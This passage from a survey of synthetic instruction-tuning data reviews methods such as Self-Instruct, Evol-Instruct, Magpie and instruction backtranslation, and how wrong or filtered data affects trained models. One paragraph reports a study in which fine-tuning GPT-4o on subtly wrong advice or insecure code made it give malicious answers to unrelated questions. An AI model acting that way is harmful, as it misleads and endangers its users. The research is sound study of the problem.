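| 240,670 examples, with rephrasings | 49.3 | 28.1 | 50.7 |

Training on the human-written data gave better results only on that data's own benchmark. Rephrasing the instructions improved results on the two tests whose instructions were worded differently from the seed instructions, and the improvement on LMentry remained when the datasets were the same size.

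Honovich and colleagues also tried replacing the generator with plain GPT-3. When GPT-3 wrote only the instructions and inputs, the trained model's validation score fell from 48.7 to 44.2. When GPT-3 wrote the responses too, the score fell to 4.1, mainly because GPT-3 often gave a correct answer and then kept writing. Wang and colleagues got usable responses from the same model, probably because their prompts included finished examples, which show where an answer should end.

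### Responses from a stronger model

Alpaca, released by Stanford in 2023, kept Self-Instruct's seed tasks but trained LLaMA on examples generated by text-davinci-003. This made instruction tuning cheap for anyone with access to a good commercial model.

The choice of teacher made a large difference. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, trained LLaMA 7B on increasing amounts of data from several datasets and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its responses to those of text-davinci-003. They fitted the win rate $w$ to the number of examples $N$ with

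$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

so a larger $\alpha$ means that each doubling of the data brings a larger gain. The value was 1.99 for Alpaca and 5.40 for Alpaca-GPT4, a version with responses from GPT-4. Doubling the data therefore helped about 2.7 times as much with the better responses.

### Rewriting tasks to make them harder

Alpaca's instructions are mostly easy. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *WizardLM*, used ChatGPT to rewrite them with a method called Evol-Instruct. For each instruction, the method picks one of six prompts at random. Five ask for a harder version, by:

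- adding a constraint
- asking about the subject in more depth
- replacing general concepts with specific ones
- requiring more steps of reasoning
- adding input data, such as a table or code.

The sixth prompt asks for a new instruction in the same field but on a rarer subject. The harder versions can add only 10 to 20 words, to keep the difficulty from rising too fast.

For example, adding a constraint to the leave request might give "Ask my supervisor for leave in 20 polite words and name the colleague who has agreed to cover my shifts that day". Because the change only adds a constraint, a correct response to this version also satisfies the original.

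The paper's examples begin with "1+1=?". From this, ChatGPT produced "In what situation does 1+1 not equal to 2?" and a question on a new subject, the speed of light. It also produced "How many times faster is light than sound in a vacuum?", which has no answer because sound can't travel through a vacuum.

The filter could easily miss a mistake like this because it does not check whether the response is correct. It removes a rewritten instruction if ChatGPT judges it equivalent to the original, or if it contains phrases copied from the rewriting prompt. It also removes short responses containing "sorry" and responses made up only of punctuation and very common words.

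Four rounds of rewriting turned Alpaca's 52,000 instructions into 250,000. Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on a random 70,000 of them. For comparison, they extended Alpaca's data to 70,000 examples and replaced its responses with ChatGPT's, so the two datasets differed mainly in their instructions. They also tested Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users shared online.

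| Training data | HumanEval (coding) | GSM8K (school math) | AlpacaEval (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, extended | 9.2 | 8.4 | 33.3 |
| Shared conversations (Vicuna) | 12.5 | 24.3 | 70.4 |
| Evol-Instruct | 24.0 | 37.2 | 75.3 |

These scores are old, but the gap between the first and last rows strongly suggests that harder instructions were more useful. The starting instructions also mattered. Rewriting the shared conversations instead of Alpaca's instructions raised the average over nine benchmarks from 59.0 to 61.9 with no extra data, while training on all 250,000 examples raised it to 60.3. The method did not depend on ChatGPT, since the average was 56.3 when Llama 2 70B did the rewriting, still far above the extended Alpaca's 43.4.

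The preprint *WizardLM* (2023) shows how much comparisons between models can depend on the judge. On the hardest instructions, human raters preferred a 7-billion-parameter WizardLM in 42.9% of cases and ChatGPT in 35.0%. GPT-4 favored ChatGPT on the same kind of instruction. The researchers suggest that people gave extra credit for tidy formatting and for code that ran.

Evol-Instruct still relied on experts to write the rewriting rules. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a model to write the rules too. One model rewrites sample instructions. Another checks for failures, such as questions that have become unsolvable, and revises the rules. The paper reports better results than with the expert rules in instruction following, math and coding.

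### Starting from topics and principles

Self-Instruct produces few questions that a model should decline or answer with a warning. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) added a second source of instructions to get more of them. They listed 20 types of question that a language model can't answer reliably, such as those about future events or those needing legal expertise. The model, LLaMA 65B, generated topics for each type, then an instruction for each combination of type and topic.

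Self-Align also changed how the model writes responses. LLaMA's prompt contains 16 principles, on matters such as ethics and outdated knowledge, and five worked examples. Before each response, LLaMA writes a short passage about which principles apply. In one example, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. The passage states that the model's knowledge ends in 2021, and the response gives the last known president and recommends checking a current source.

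The researchers then trained LLaMA on the questions and responses, leaving out the principles, examples and intermediate passages. This saves more than 1,700 tokens per prompt. Sun and colleagues report that it also worked better than keeping the principles in the prompt. However, the trained model's responses were often too short, and it sometimes recited encyclopedia text without answering the question. Further training on responses written under a prompt that encouraged detail addressed both problems.

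The whole Self-Align process used fewer than 300 lines of human writing and no stronger model, so the data is self-generated. The final model outperformed text-davinci-003 and Alpaca on some benchmarks. Self-Align's base model was about nine times as large as the original Alpaca, so its lead over Alpaca is weak evidence that its data was better.

### Letting a chat model write the user's message

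Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format, with markers showing where the user's and assistant's turns begin. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama 3 Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn. The most plausible continuation was a user's message, so the model wrote one, such as "What material should I use to build a nest?" *Magpie* then sent each message back to the model in the normal way and saved the response.

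Magpie needs no seed tasks and no prompt describing what to write. It needs a model that has already learned the chat format, so it would not have worked with plain GPT-3. It works even if instruction tuning excluded the user's messages from the loss, as is standard. Xu and colleagues suggest that models still retain some memory of what their training instructions were like.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generated 3 million instructions this way in about an hour and a half on four GPUs, and generating the responses took another 50 hours. The total cost was about $0.12 per 1,000 examples, compared with roughly $11 per 1,000 instructions for Self-Instruct in 2022.

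The researchers trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on several datasets. The table gives 2024 scores for win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, and for accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, written by Llama 3 8B | 100,000 | 7.2 | Not reported |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5 | 42.9 |
| WildChat (human conversations with GPT models) | 652,000 | 14.6 | 48.8 |
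| Magpie, written by Llama 3 8B | 300,000 | 22.0 | Not reported |
| Magpie, written by Llama 3 70B and filtered | 300,000 | 25.1 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own Llama 3 8B Instruct | Over 10 million | 22.9 | 71.7 |

The same 8-billion-parameter model generated the Self-Instruct data and one of the Magpie sets, so the large gap between their scores comes from how the model was prompted and the amount of data. The amount is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since GenQA, another generated dataset, has 6.47 million conversations and scored only 9.1.

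Magpie's data was weak in math because the model mostly imitated everyday users, and over half of the tasks were requests for information. Magpie therefore added 150,000 math, coding and reasoning examples, generated by first telling the model that it was, for example, a math assistant, which changed the kind of user message it wrote. The added examples raised the GSM8K score to 63.1, still below that of Meta's model.

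Magpie's 300,000 examples depend on Meta's 10 million, so they can't replace them. Llama 3 Instruct could imitate users and answer them well only because Meta had already trained it on the larger set. Magpie transfers part of what Llama 3 Instruct learned from that training to a model that lacks it.

### Working backward from human-written text

Self-Instruct generates an instruction first and then a response. Instruction backtranslation reverses this order by taking existing text from the web and having a model write an instruction for it. This assumes that the web already contains good answers to many questions that nobody wrote down. Reverse Preference Optimization also fits an instruction to an existing response, but uses responses written by a model.

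Li and colleagues began with 3,200 human-written instructions and responses, and 502,000 passages from web pages. They then followed four steps:

1. Train LLaMA on the 3,200 examples in reverse, so that it predicts the instruction from the response.
2. Use this model to write an instruction for each web passage.
3. Train another copy of LLaMA on the same examples in the normal direction, and have it rate each new pair for quality on a five-point scale.
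4. Train LLaMA on the original examples and the best-rated pairs, then use the improved model to rate all the pairs again and repeat the training.

For instance, the model read a passage describing the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts and wrote the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." The passage answers that fairly well, although it isn't quite a list.

After two rounds, 41,821 pairs had the highest rating. The 65-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, Humpback, beat text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. LIMA, trained on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, won 62.7%, and Guanaco, trained on 9,000 human-written ones, won 71.8%. A version of Humpback built on Llama 2 70B won 87.9%, while Meta's own chat model, which used 1.4 million human annotations, won 92.7%. All these results date from 2023.

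Adding more web pairs improved the model only when the rating step was included. The win rate then kept rising as the data grew, with an $\alpha$ of 6.95, the highest of the eight datasets compared. Used alone, the web pairs did not beat the human-written examples, and they worked best when combined with them.

LLaMA nevertheless judged quality poorly. In a test on 250 pairs, an expert had marked 20% as good. Of the pairs LLaMA selected in the first round, 44% were good, but it found only 9% of all the good pairs. In the second round, 52% of its selections were good, and it found 44% of the good pairs. The corresponding figures for GPT-4 were 88% and 92%. LLaMA's selection therefore improved the data, although about half of the pairs it kept in this test were not good.

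The paper's examples also need checking. One is meant to show Humpback improving on a model trained only on the 3,200 seeds. The problem asks for the speed of a runner who covers 6 miles in 45 minutes. The seed model answers 4 miles per hour and Humpback answers 13.33, but the correct answer is 8.

Backtranslation also has trouble with instructions about form. Li and colleagues report that Humpback responded poorly when asked for specific formats, such as pictures made of text characters. This is understandable, because an instruction inferred from a web page will mostly describe the page's subject, and few pages would lead a model to infer a request for 20 casual words.

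### Having the model grade its own responses

Backtranslation uses the model's ratings to choose among human-written responses, while self-rewarding training, introduced in 2024, has the model rate its own responses. The model answers each generated instruction several times and scores the answers. DPO then trains it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one, and the process repeats with the improved model. Since the same model does the grading, its grading may improve along with its answers.

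I-SHEEP, from the same year, has the model write instructions and responses and then assess them. It discards low-scoring pairs and trains the model on the rest with ordinary supervised learning, again over several rounds. Unlike self-rewarding training, it never uses bad responses as examples of what to avoid.

Both methods depend on a judge with the same gaps in knowledge as the writer. A model that misclassifies casual messages as polite may write one and then give it full marks. Judges also tend to score longer responses higher, so repeated training can make responses longer without making them better. Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-Self-Instruct*, encountered this length bias with an external reward model and reduced it by including length in the score, so that the shorter of two similarly rated responses won.

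### Checking each constraint

AutoIF avoids general ratings by keeping only responses that pass its model-written programs, so it can't cover constraints such as tone.

*UltraIF* (An, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced the programs with questions. It used Llama 3.1 70B to break down real user instructions. For example, the model removes the tone requirement from "In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books" and writes the question "Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone?"

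They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, the composer, to do the reverse. It takes the simpler instruction and writes the fuller one, along with the question that checks the added constraint. The composer can be run on its own output to add more constraints. Because it was trained on real instructions, the constraints it adds should resemble those that people ask for.

Another model writes several responses to each new instruction, and a judge answers the checking questions about them. A response that passes can be used for supervised training or paired with a failing response as preference data. The researchers do not separately check that the constraints are compatible, arguing that the composer has learned from instructions whose constraints were compatible. Skipping this check saves money but risks conflicts when the composer adds several constraints in a row.

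The next table compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first three used 70B to write and judge responses, and the fourth used the 8B Instruct model. IFEval scores are for whole prompts with strict checking.

| Training | IFEval | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIF, 10,000 examples | 47.1 | 80.6 | 60.4 |
| UltraIF, 10,000 examples | 54.0 | 81.9 | 59.5 |
| UltraIF, with 8,000 more for DPO | 58.2 | 83.6 | 60.0 |
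| UltraIF, 175,000 examples and 20,000 for DPO | 71.4 | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 81.3 | 63.4 |

With equal amounts of data, UltraIF's clearest advantage over AutoIF was on IFEval, where programs can check every constraint. It did slightly worse than AutoIF on FollowBench, which includes constraints that programs can't check. These results support the composer's instructions more than the use of questions to check responses.

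An and colleagues describe the model from the large run as matching Meta's model. It did on IFEval, but it was slightly behind on InfoBench and FollowBench, and in the third turn of conversations on the Multi-IF benchmark it scored 46.9 to Meta's 51.3. They call the setup "self-alignment" because the teacher was only the Instruct version of the model they were training. But that version had already been through Meta's training, and the 70B model had prepared the composer's data.

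The 8B teacher was not clearly worse than the 70B teacher. With 10,000 supervised examples, the student scored 55.8 on IFEval with the 8B teacher and 54.0 with the 70B teacher, but it did better with the 70B teacher on InfoBench and FollowBench.

### Reasoning before writing the task

Yu and colleagues' CoT-Self-Instruct ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought") uses current models' ability to reason at length before they answer. The model receives two seed tasks and reasons about how to write a new one of similar difficulty. For general instructions, it first lists what the seeds have in common and makes a plan. Both seeds come from the same category because combining a story request with a coding problem could produce an unnatural task.

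For questions with a definite answer, the model works out the answer while writing the question. It then tries to answer the finished question several times without seeing its earlier reasoning. A filter called Answer-Consistency discards the question if the most common answer doesn't match the original one, because the question is then probably faulty or too hard.

Qwen3-4B wrote the questions for the main experiment, and the researchers trained the base version of the same model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model makes several attempts at each question and training favors those that score above their average. The table shows average accuracy on three math tests and one science test.

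| Training questions | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1% |
| s1k, a curated set used as the seeds | 893 | 44.6% |
| Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 42.7% |
| Self-Instruct, with reasoning for the answers only | 5,000 | 49.5% |
| The same, filtered by majority vote | 3,467 | 53.6% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| The same, filtered by majority vote | 4,034 | 55.1% |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, filtered by Answer-Consistency | 2,926 | 57.2% |
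| The same, with more questions | 10,000 | 58.7% |

Reasoning about the answers produced the largest single gain, 6.8 points. Reasoning while writing the questions added 3.5 points, but only 1.5 when the questions written with and without reasoning both went through a majority-vote filter, which drops a question unless at least half of the model's answers agree. Much of the benefit of reasoning while writing math questions therefore seems to come from avoiding bad ones, which a filter can also remove.

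Planning helped more with general instructions. For these, the model writes only the instruction, and a reward model scores the responses during training. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs per dataset and averaged its win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks.

| Source of instructions | No filter | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| People (WildChat) | 46.8 | 50.7 |
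| Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 53.9 | 54.7 |

For the generated data, the filter compared 32 candidate instructions from each pair of seeds. It scored each candidate by the worst of several responses to it and kept the candidate with the highest score. An unclear instruction is likely to get at least one bad response, so this favors clear ones. CoT-Self-Instruct still led Self-Instruct by 5.6 points after filtering.

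A later experiment used online DPO, in which the model generates new responses during training. Training on filtered CoT-Self-Instruct data gave a score of 67.1, compared with 63.1 for human instructions. The human instructions were unfiltered, so the comparison favors the generated data. The seeds were also a filtered selection of human requests, so the generated instructions were modeled on good human writing.

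In all of these experiments, the dataset no longer needs responses for the model to copy, only instructions and either an answer or a reward model to score the model's attempts. In self-play methods, one model also sets the problems it solves, and a program such as a code interpreter checks the solutions. These checks are most dependable for math and code, so the methods are harder to apply to requests like the polite message.

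### Who writes the data and who checks it

In several frameworks, an instruction-tuned model writes data for its own base model. This is close to self-generation, but it still counts as distillation because the tuned model has learned from data the base model never saw. The difference can be small in practice. When Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base write its own questions, CoT-Self-Instruct again did better than Self-Instruct.

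The table describes the main experiments for each framework.

| Framework | Who writes the instruction | Who writes the response | Who filters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, from 175 seeds | GPT-3 | A program | Self-generated |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002, from 15 seeds | text-davinci-002 | A program | Distilled |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from 175 seeds | text-davinci-003 | A program | Distilled |
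| Evol-Instruct | ChatGPT, rewriting Alpaca's instructions | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and simple rules | Distilled |
| Self-Align | LLaMA 65B, from seeds and topics | LLaMA 65B, guided by principles | A program | Self-generated |
| Magpie | Llama 3 Instruct, with no seeds | Llama 3 Instruct | Optional model ratings | Distilled |
| Instruction backtranslation | LLaMA, from web passages | People, on the web | LLaMA | Self-generated instructions, human responses |
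| Self-rewarding training | A language model, from seeds | The model in training | The model in training | Self-generated responses |
| I-SHEEP | The model in training | The model in training | The model in training | Self-generated |
| AutoIF | A language model | A language model | Programs that a model wrote | Either, depending on the models |
| UltraIF | An 8B composer, trained on a 70B model's output | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B or 70B | The same model, using generated questions | Distilled |
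| CoT-Self-Instruct, for math and science | Qwen3-4B, from 893 seeds | Qwen3-4B writes the reference answer, and the model in training writes the attempts | Qwen3-4B, by majority vote | Distilled questions, self-generated attempts |

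## How good is self-generated data, and does filtering repair it?

Self-generated data contains many wrong answers and covers some kinds of request poorly. Wrong answers in the training data harm models less than one might expect, and filtering them out often helps only a little. Filters help most when they use information the model lacks, such as the result of running a program. A model that checks its own answers is likely to miss the mistakes it makes consistently.

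### Why a model can't fill its own gaps

Self-generated data can contain only what the model's earlier training makes it likely to write. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when someone else supplies facts a model lacks. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model without instruction tuning, factual questions and collected 170 answers to each. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions.

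They then trained the model on one group of facts at a time and tested it on other questions. The table shows accuracy at the best point in training and after 50 passes through the data.

| Facts in the training data | Best point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's most likely answer was always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Its most likely answer was right with some prompts | 43.6% | 43.2% |
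| Only its random samples were ever right | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts slowly, and learning them made it worse at recalling others. After 50 passes through unknown facts, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had always got right before. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites the possible explanation that after a model learns new facts, the new answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

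This is mainly a risk of distilled data, because a teacher model's answers often contain facts the student hasn't learned. When a model generates its own data, its wrong answers are already likely under that model, so training on them probably strengthens existing errors. Gekhman and colleagues didn't measure that effect because they used only true facts.

Their second row is encouraging for self-generated data. The most useful facts were those the model got right only some of the time, and a developer who can tell which answers are correct can collect these facts by sampling several answers and keeping the correct one.

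### How much wrong data a model tolerates

About 42% of the responses checked in Self-Instruct's data were wrong, yet GPT-3 improved after training on it. Researchers later added errors deliberately to find out how many a model can tolerate.

*Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* tested models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, corrupting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of 11,265 training responses. When the corrupted responses were answers to other questions, average accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to zero as the corrupted share rose. When they were fluent but deliberately contradicted the request, accuracy was still about 25% at high levels of corruption. The models' grammar stayed nearly perfect in both cases, so fluent output did not show that the training data was sound. The more capable models learned to contradict requests more thoroughly, and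 Phi-4-mini, the most accurate model before training, lost the most accuracy.

Reversing the letters in a quarter of the responses did far more damage, bringing accuracy close to zero, but a model writing its own data is unlikely to make that mistake. Even the deliberately wrong responses followed a single rule, which a model can learn. Ordinary mistakes are less consistent and may do less harm. The study also didn't test altering less than 25% of the responses.

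Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested error rates as low as 10%. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in each of four fields, and a judge model graded its answers to 100 new questions per field. The table shows how many answers the judge rated poor or harmful when the planted errors were obvious.

| Wrong training examples | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
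| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o without this training | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the damage came when wrong examples outnumbered correct ones. The paper contradicts itself about lower levels, calling the effect of 10% to 25% wrong data insignificant in one place and dramatic in another. The table supports the first description for serious errors, but the number of answers rated excellent dropped sharply, from 89 to 16 in finance with only 10% wrong data. The researchers never trained GPT-4o on entirely correct data, so the training itself, rather than the wrong examples, may have caused that drop.

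Training on wrong data can also affect a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. When 25% of the data was subtly wrong health advice, the model began to give malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. With insecure code, this happened at 75%. Fewer than 200 correct examples were enough to almost eliminate the behavior. These errors were also deliberate, and a model's unintentional errors may not have this effect.

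Later training can make errors in the fine-tuning data matter less. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on school math in hundreds of configurations, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Accuracy after fine-tuning barely correlated with accuracy after reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that strict filtering of reasoning steps may be less necessary than checking answers during reinforcement learning, provided the reasoning keeps its structure. They tested only one model and one dataset.

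### Narrow coverage

The topics in a generated dataset depend on the examples in the prompt and the model's own tendencies. Self-Instruct's prompts include eight existing tasks, so new tasks tend to resemble them. Magpie's prompts include no examples, and over half of its tasks were requests for information.

Coding is one of the gaps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, searched Alpaca's 52,002 examples for the names of programming languages and found 718 that involved coding, or 1.4%. Alpaca is distilled data, but it grew from Self-Instruct's seed tasks. Coding made up 16% of a collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT, which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) assembled for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. That is more than ten times Alpaca's share, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a search for language names misses some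 coding tasks and people don't share a random sample of their conversations.

Gudibande and colleagues measured variety by pairing each request in their collection with the most similar other one and scoring the pair with BLEU, which counts shared words and short phrases. The average was 8%, compared with 61% for the human-written Super-NaturalInstructions, so human authorship doesn't guarantee variety. The 61% is probably so high because many examples in that dataset share a task definition.

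Like ROUGE-L, BLEU measures variety of wording, which can differ from variety of tasks. A hundred requests for leave would look varied if each used different words, so researchers also need to count topics or skills.

Filtering can't add missing topics and can make rare ones rarer. The filter in *AlpaGasus* removed 82% of all examples and 88% of the coding examples, of which only 85 remained. The trained model showed no advantage in coding, and Chen and colleagues blame the lack of coding data. A better repair is to generate more data on the missing subject, as Magpie did for math.

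### Style without substance

*The False Promise* is best known for its warning about imitation. Gudibande and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's responses, then had about 70 crowd workers compare the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models did worse on tests with known answers than these ratings suggested. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

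| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Varied ChatGPT responses | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22% | 27% |

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, close to the 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. The share of responses in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98% after imitation training. One answer about a reinforcement learning method had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT's, but its content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

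This happens with distilled data because the teacher has learned facts that the student hasn't. The student can copy the form of an answer that relies on those facts, which trains it to answer confidently whether or not it has learned them. Gudibande and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid imitating better models. A year later, Gekhman and colleagues published results on unknown facts that support this reasoning.

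Self-generated data has no such knowledge gap, because the same model writes the data and trains on it. This encourages less guessing, but the model may still sound more competent without becoming so. High ratings for a model trained on its own text should therefore be checked against tests with known answers.

The criticism does not hold in every case. In the third row of the table, data aimed at factual questions raised accuracy, probably by teaching LLaMA to give short answers from knowledge it already had. Distillation can also improve skills when the tasks are hard enough, as when Evol-Instruct's data improved LLaMA's school math.

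### Filtering by rating and by length

For *AlpaGasus*, ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each Alpaca response from 0 to 5. Chen and colleagues kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA on them. GPT-4 preferred the resulting models to those trained on all 52,002 examples. People also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 prompts, and the one trained on filtered data won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. It also trained in about a fifth of the time.

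The gains were much smaller on tests with known answers. The filtered 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than the unfiltered one on three benchmarks but 2.1 points lower on MMLU, which tests knowledge, so cutting so much data hurt knowledge at least. The filtered model still beat one trained on 9,000 randomly chosen examples on all four benchmarks, so the ratings contained some useful information.

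Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tried a simpler filter that kept the 1,000 examples with the longest responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, rated most of these only 3.5, so the *AlpaGasus* filter would have discarded them. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each trained model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
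|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.7% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 highest-rated examples | 2.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| LIMA, 1,000 examples chosen or written by people | 2.7% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 longest examples | 3.2% | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| 1,000 longest, with responses rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.0% | 8.4% | 11.7% |

Training on the longest examples matched or slightly beat training on the highest-rated ones, but not on every test. On MT-Bench, another benchmark scored by a judge model, Mistral scored 6.06 out of 10 with the highest-rated examples and 5.80 with the longest. Rewriting the responses helped more than any selection method, though it also added knowledge and style from a stronger model.

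Judge models' bias toward long answers doesn't fully explain why they prefer models trained on long responses, which write longer answers. Zhao and colleagues forced the other models to write longer answers, but padding may have made those answers worse. In a fairer test, they used prompts to bring Mistral models trained on different data to similar answer lengths, and the judges still preferred the one trained on the longest examples. In a separate test with Llama 2 7B, people told to ignore length preferred the model trained on the longest examples to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. Alpaca's responses are mostly short, so its longest ones may show a model how to give a full answer.

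The result also casts doubt on the ratings. If examples with mediocre accuracy scores train a model as well as top-rated ones, response accuracy probably did not limit these models' performance. A developer who filters the data with one judge model and tests the result with a similar one may also be measuring preferences the two judges share.

Later work has found similarly modest effects. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), a judge model and a ROUGE-L filter both chose better subsets than random selection, but neither subset beat the full dataset. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing wrong answers, or replacing them with correct ones, made very little difference. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) suggests changing the training order instead. Mixing noisy generated examples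 with good human ones diluted the human ones, so the researchers trained on the generated data first and the human data last.

### Do stronger teachers give better data?

Replacing a model's flawed answers with a stronger model's can help, as it did for GPT-3 when InstructGPT-003 rewrote its responses. But in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found many cases in which a stronger model was not a better teacher. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small models on the results. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was usually a better teacher than the 27-billion-parameter version, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than Llama 3.1 405B.

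GPT-4 did worst in a separate comparison of seven teachers. Its student averaged 5.7 on two benchmarks, while the student of Qwen2.5 72B averaged 16.2. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judge models scored GPT-4's shorter responses lower. Length may be part of the reason, but GPT-4's student also came last on the measure that adjusts for it.

Correctness doesn't explain these differences either. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, compared nine teachers on math questions that all nine had answered correctly. The more accurate teachers still didn't consistently produce more accurate students. Hu and colleagues argue that a good answer is one the student can learn without changing much, and they estimate the cost of learning answer $a$ to question $q$ as

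$$S(q,a) = (1-\lambda)\,d_A^2\,\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2 + \lambda\,d_A d_Q\,(\mu_A \cdot \mu_Q)$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_Q$ are the student's average loss per token on the answer and the question, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are averages of its internal states over the same tokens, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Other things being equal, the formula gives a lower value when the student already assigns the answer a high probability. The method samples from the correct answers with the lowest values and recalculates the values as the student trains. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 60.3 on six benchmarks with this method, 56.8 with the next best one, and 31.5 when the researchers selected answers by the student's loss alone.

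A model usually assigns high probability to its own answers, which gives self-generated data an advantage. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B did 1.94% worse on a programming benchmark after training on data from a more capable Qwen3 model than after training on its own data. Xu and colleagues got their best results for Gemma 2 2B with responses from its instruction-tuned version. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) recommends generating multilingual data with a teacher from the student's model family.

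*Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) concludes that small teachers often suit small students better, but its method for matching teachers to prompts still assigned many prompts to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so a larger teacher isn't always worse. A stronger teacher probably helps most on prompts the student answers incorrectly. When the student can already answer correctly, how well the response suits the student seems to matter more than the teacher's strength.

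### When the model filters its own data

A filter's value depends on which errors it catches. If a share $p$ of the answers are right, and the filter accepts a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, the share of right answers afterward is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

In Self-Instruct's data, $p = 0.58$. If a filter accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the filtered data is 86% right. If it accepts 80% of wrong ones instead, the filtered data is only 61% right.

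A model that judges its own answers may miss its errors, because the gap in knowledge that produced an error also hides it. Sampling several answers and taking a majority vote helps with some errors. Asked for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, PaLM 2-S sometimes answered Belmopan and sometimes Punta Gorda, which is correct. A majority vote would select Punta Gorda if the model gave that answer more often. Asked where a place called Benedict was, the model named a different state each time, so a vote could at least reveal that its answers were unreliable. But if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, voting leaves the error in the data.

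A different model can catch some of these errors, as ChatGPT did for Alpaca. But if that model is stronger, its filtering passes some of its knowledge into the data, which is then no longer purely self-generated.

A verifier avoids sharing the model's blind spots when its result doesn't depend on what the model knows. Running code against existing tests, comparing an output with a known answer and counting words all meet this condition. Tests that the model writes itself may not, because it can misread the task the same way when writing the code and the tests.

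*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) used tests to filter a model's own programs before training the model on them. The filter kept 67% of the programs for one coding benchmark, 62% for another and 28% for DS-1000. Filtering improved the trained model's first attempts on all three. When the model had several attempts at each problem, filtering clearly helped only on DS-1000, where most of the programs had failed the tests.

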